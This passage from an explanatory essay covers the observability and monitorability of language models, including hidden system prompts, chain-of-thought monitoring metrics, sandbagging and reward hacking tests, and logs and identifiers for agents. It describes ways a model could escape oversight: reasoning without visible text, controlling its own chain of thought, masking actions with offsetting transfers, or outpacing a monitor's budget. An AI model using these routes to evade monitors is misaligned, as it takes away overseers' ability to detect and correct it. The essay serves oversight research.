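Mamba, a family of language models built from state-space equations, comes closest to that form. Its layers have explicit matrices A, B and C, although these change with each token. Mabrok and Zafari (2025) used these matrices in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* to compute how strongly each token affects all later outputs. Their score combines how far the token moves the state, how long the effect lasts and how clearly it shows in the output. The score was higher for larger models and for those with more training data, but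 they tested only three models, which is thin evidence for a general trend. Like a Hankel singular value, the score combines controllability and observability, so a low score doesn't show which of the two is weak.

### What can a reader infer from the text?

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, asked whether the text a model writes is enough to determine its state. They define the state as the window of recent tokens that the model uses to choose the next one. Each step adds a new token to the end of the window and drops the oldest. A reader who records the output therefore knows the last t tokens of the window after t steps, and the whole window once the output fills it. If she also knows the starting prompt, she knows the state at every step.

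In this sense an ordinary language model is observable, but only because it feeds the words it outputs back to itself as its memory. Liu and colleagues prove that if a model can feed back arbitrary lists of numbers instead, it may be impossible to recover the state from the output. Even with an ordinary model, someone with the weights could compute all the activations from the text but might still be unable to interpret them.

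Observability also fails when the provider adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user can't see. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with user prompts taken from film reviews. They varied what was hidden and counted how many of the possibilities led to exactly the same text, even after as many as 100 tokens. The table gives the size of the largest such group:

| What the provider hides | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
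|---|---|---|
| a single token | 35% | 20% |
| an average of ten tokens, which need not match any real word | 70% | 15% |
| how many of its own top predictions the model stores from one step to the next | about 80% | about 30% |

The company that runs the model, not the AI, chooses these hidden settings, so the company can control a part of the state that the user cannot observe.

Users can learn more by choosing their prompts well, just as some sales revealed more than others in the warehouse with an unknown price. When the researchers optimized a user prompt to tell 1,000 hidden tokens apart in GPT-2, the largest group it failed to separate fell to about 1% of the tokens. But even the best prompt they found didn't make the model fully observable.

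Reading more of a model's output doesn't reliably reveal its state. Liu and colleagues constructed hidden prompts that produced the same text as a harmless one for a while and then diverged, so identical outputs so far don't prove that two systems are in the same state. These experiments used small, old models and very short hidden prompts, so the percentages may not apply to current products. However, the proof that a hidden prompt can make the state unobservable doesn't depend on model size.

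### How researchers measure monitorability

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text lets overseers observe the AI itself as well as its environment. The overseer is often another language model, known as a monitor, that reads the reasoning, the actions or both.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of interest about an agent's behavior from its reasoning or other internal information. The information has to be present and the monitor has to be able to understand it, but the reasoning doesn't have to be complete. If a model doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that can multiply will still follow. Monitorability is thus closer to inferring one property than to recovering the whole state.

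*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measures it with three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change something about the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests check whether it can tell how the model reached its answer.
- Outcome-property tests check whether it can detect some property of the result, for example when the model works on coding tasks that have no honest solution.

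The score, g-mean² (the squared geometric mean), is the product of two rates, the share of relevant cases that the monitor catches and the share of irrelevant cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% of relevant cases and clears 80% of irrelevant ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no irrelevant cases.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because the model might have given the same answer without the intervention. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. Suppose a hint points to a wrong answer, which the model gives 6 times without the hint and 18 times with it. The hint raises the rate from 20% to 60%, so it accounts for about two thirds of those 18 answers. A monitor can't be expected to find signs of the hint in the rest.

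Even if a hint has no effect, the wrong answer will by chance be more frequent with it than without it in about half of all experiments. The original method kept all such cases and then lowered the monitor's score for missing an effect that didn't exist. The revised method randomly splits the 30 runs in each group, using 18 to check that the effect is large enough to be credible and the other 12 to compute the score.

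This correction removed one apparent warning sign, a fall in monitorability during a training run. The fall had appeared in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. Guan and colleagues found that after about 600 training steps the model hardly sandbagged in this test, so there were too few cases to measure and the apparent decline was noise. Anyone comparing models or conditions therefore has to check first that the behavior the monitor is looking for is common enough in both.

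Other measures of monitorability don't require a model to misbehave. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate whether a person could follow a chain of thought and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models of the time scored highly on both. The researchers recommend the method for tracking how design decisions affect monitorability, but warn that it doesn't test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

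*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators fail together, the earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. A high score on a test of one condition is therefore not enough to show that monitoring works.

### Are more capable models harder to monitor?

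*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Developers can often match the capability of a large model that reasons briefly by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be easier to monitor, but it costs more to run because it generates more text. How well overseers can monitor a model therefore depends on how much of its work it does in text, as well as on its capability.

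Overseers can also improve the monitor. When a weak monitor watched a strong agent, letting the monitor reason for longer improved the results, and the gain was larger if it could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies also helped.

The worry is that future models will do less of their work in text or will be better able to choose what the text contains. In the first case, the written reasoning that serves as a sensor would no longer capture part of the model's state. In the second, the model could alter the sensor's reading. Researchers track the first problem by testing what a model can do without writing any reasoning, and the second by asking it to control what its reasoning contains. They call this second ability chain-of-thought controllability, where "controllability" means the AI's control over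 its own sensor.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning text, and took this as a good sign for monitoring. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but the gains shrank as size increased. The ability fell quickly with longer reasoning and with more post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text.

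OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It found that models can do more without written reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can also increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

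Reinforcement learning is a common part of post-training, so the November result complicates the March result. The effect of post-training probably depends on what developers train on and what they reward.

The link with perplexity is harder to avoid, since the main aim of the first stage of training is to predict text better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiles evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without written reasoning. draganover asks all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models, and also points to looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before they produce a token. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one. In terms of the four axes, such a model takes more steps in depth for each step of generation, so more of its computation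 produces no text.

Developers may be able to counteract some loss of monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about its output, in the sense of mutual information. This stage doesn't use a monitor, which reduces the risk of teaching the model to evade one. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because earlier training had shortened it or penalized the model whenever a monitor objected. In models without such damage, the extra training made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses.

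These results show that a model's capability alone doesn't determine how monitorable it is. They don't refute the trend OpenAI describes, because a model could write more informative reasoning and still be able to do more without it.

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute used 25 expert interviews to describe the current state of oversight, how robust it is to advances in capability, and how it could deteriorate.

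### Capability is not the same as influence

These findings are about capability, so they don't settle whether giving an AI more influence makes its environment harder to observe. A simple script with authority to make payments has much more influence over a company's accounts than a highly capable model that can only read them. The studies of monitorability described above compare models, training methods, amounts of reasoning and monitors, but none of them keeps the model fixed and varies its tools or permissions.

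Such an experiment would be easy to design. In some runs, a model managing a simulated company's accounts could only change standing payments. In others, the same model could also make one-off transfers. For each set of permissions, the monitor would see a complete log of the model's actions in half the runs and only the bank balances in the other half. The monitor would then have to infer the standing payment.

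The linear theory predicts that the additional permission should not change what the monitor can infer if the log is complete. Without a complete log, the permission should prevent the monitor from determining the payment, because a transfer can imitate or offset it. If the permission made the monitor do worse even with a complete log, the linear theory would not explain it.

One possible cause is the volume of the log. The theory assumes that overseers can process every entry, but a real monitor has limited time. Suppose it can check 1,000 actions a day and catches 90% of the harmful ones it checks. If the AI takes 1,000 actions a day, the monitor can check them all and catches 90% of the harmful ones. If new tools allow the AI to take 5,000 and the monitor checks a random fifth of them, it catches only 18%, even though the log is complete. Overseers could restore the original rate by paying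 for five times as much monitoring, so the loss depends on their budget as well as the AI's influence.

The researchers would also have to control for changes in the AI's behavior. An AI with more tools might reason for longer, which would make it easier to monitor. It might also misbehave more or less often, which could change the score for the same reason that the sandbagging test showed a false decline. The fairest comparison would use tasks the AI can complete with either set of permissions and plant the same number of harmful actions under each set.

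### Turning hidden actions into recorded ones

When the AI's inputs are hidden, overseers may be unable to recover the state, but recording those inputs removes this particular obstacle. For an AI agent, three measures can help to do so:

| Measure | What it tells overseers | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| identifier | which agent took an action | actions taken without the identifier |
| activity log | what the agent did, and when | actions outside the logged tools, and effects that the entries don't describe |
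| real-time monitoring | what the agent is doing now | anything the monitor overlooks or cannot see |

An identifier is a label on an agent's messages or transactions that shows which agent they came from. Whether overseers need one depends on what they want to infer. Suppose three agents share one login to a bank account, and the bank records every transfer but not who made it. The overseers can still work out the balance and the standing payment, because they know the total of the agents' transfers. But if one agent sends money to the wrong supplier, they can't tell which one to stop. If each agent has its own login, the overseers can also tell from the records which agent made each transfer.

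An activity log has to cover the actions that can hide something, such as the one-off transfers in the bank account. The same principle applies when a user of a language model can't see the system prompt. If the provider publishes the prompt, it becomes a known input that the user no longer has to guess from the model's replies.

Real-time monitoring provides the same information as a log, but early enough to act on it. A monitor that reads each payment request can have a payment stopped, whereas a log read at the end of the month can explain a loss only after it has happened. To make this possible, the system must hold risky actions until the monitor has finished checking them, which slows the agent down. If the monitor sees only completed actions, it is too late to intervene unless something delays their effects.

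In April 2026, Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI was already using monitors that read the chain of thought to detect misbehavior in frontier models and in agents deployed inside the company. One target was reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success instead of doing the task. Guan and colleagues also added monitorability results to the published documentation for several models, including o3 and GPT-5 from 2025. They said OpenAI would report such results for future frontier reasoning models as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy.

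OpenAI tries to avoid applying strong training pressure directly to a model's reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. The precaution is needed because the AI writes this record itself. A log of actions can avoid that weakness if someone other than the agent keeps it. For example, if an agent runs a script that makes 40 payments, its own log might record only that it ran a script. The bank's log lists all 40 payments, whichever tool the agent used, and the agent can't change it without access to the bank's systems.
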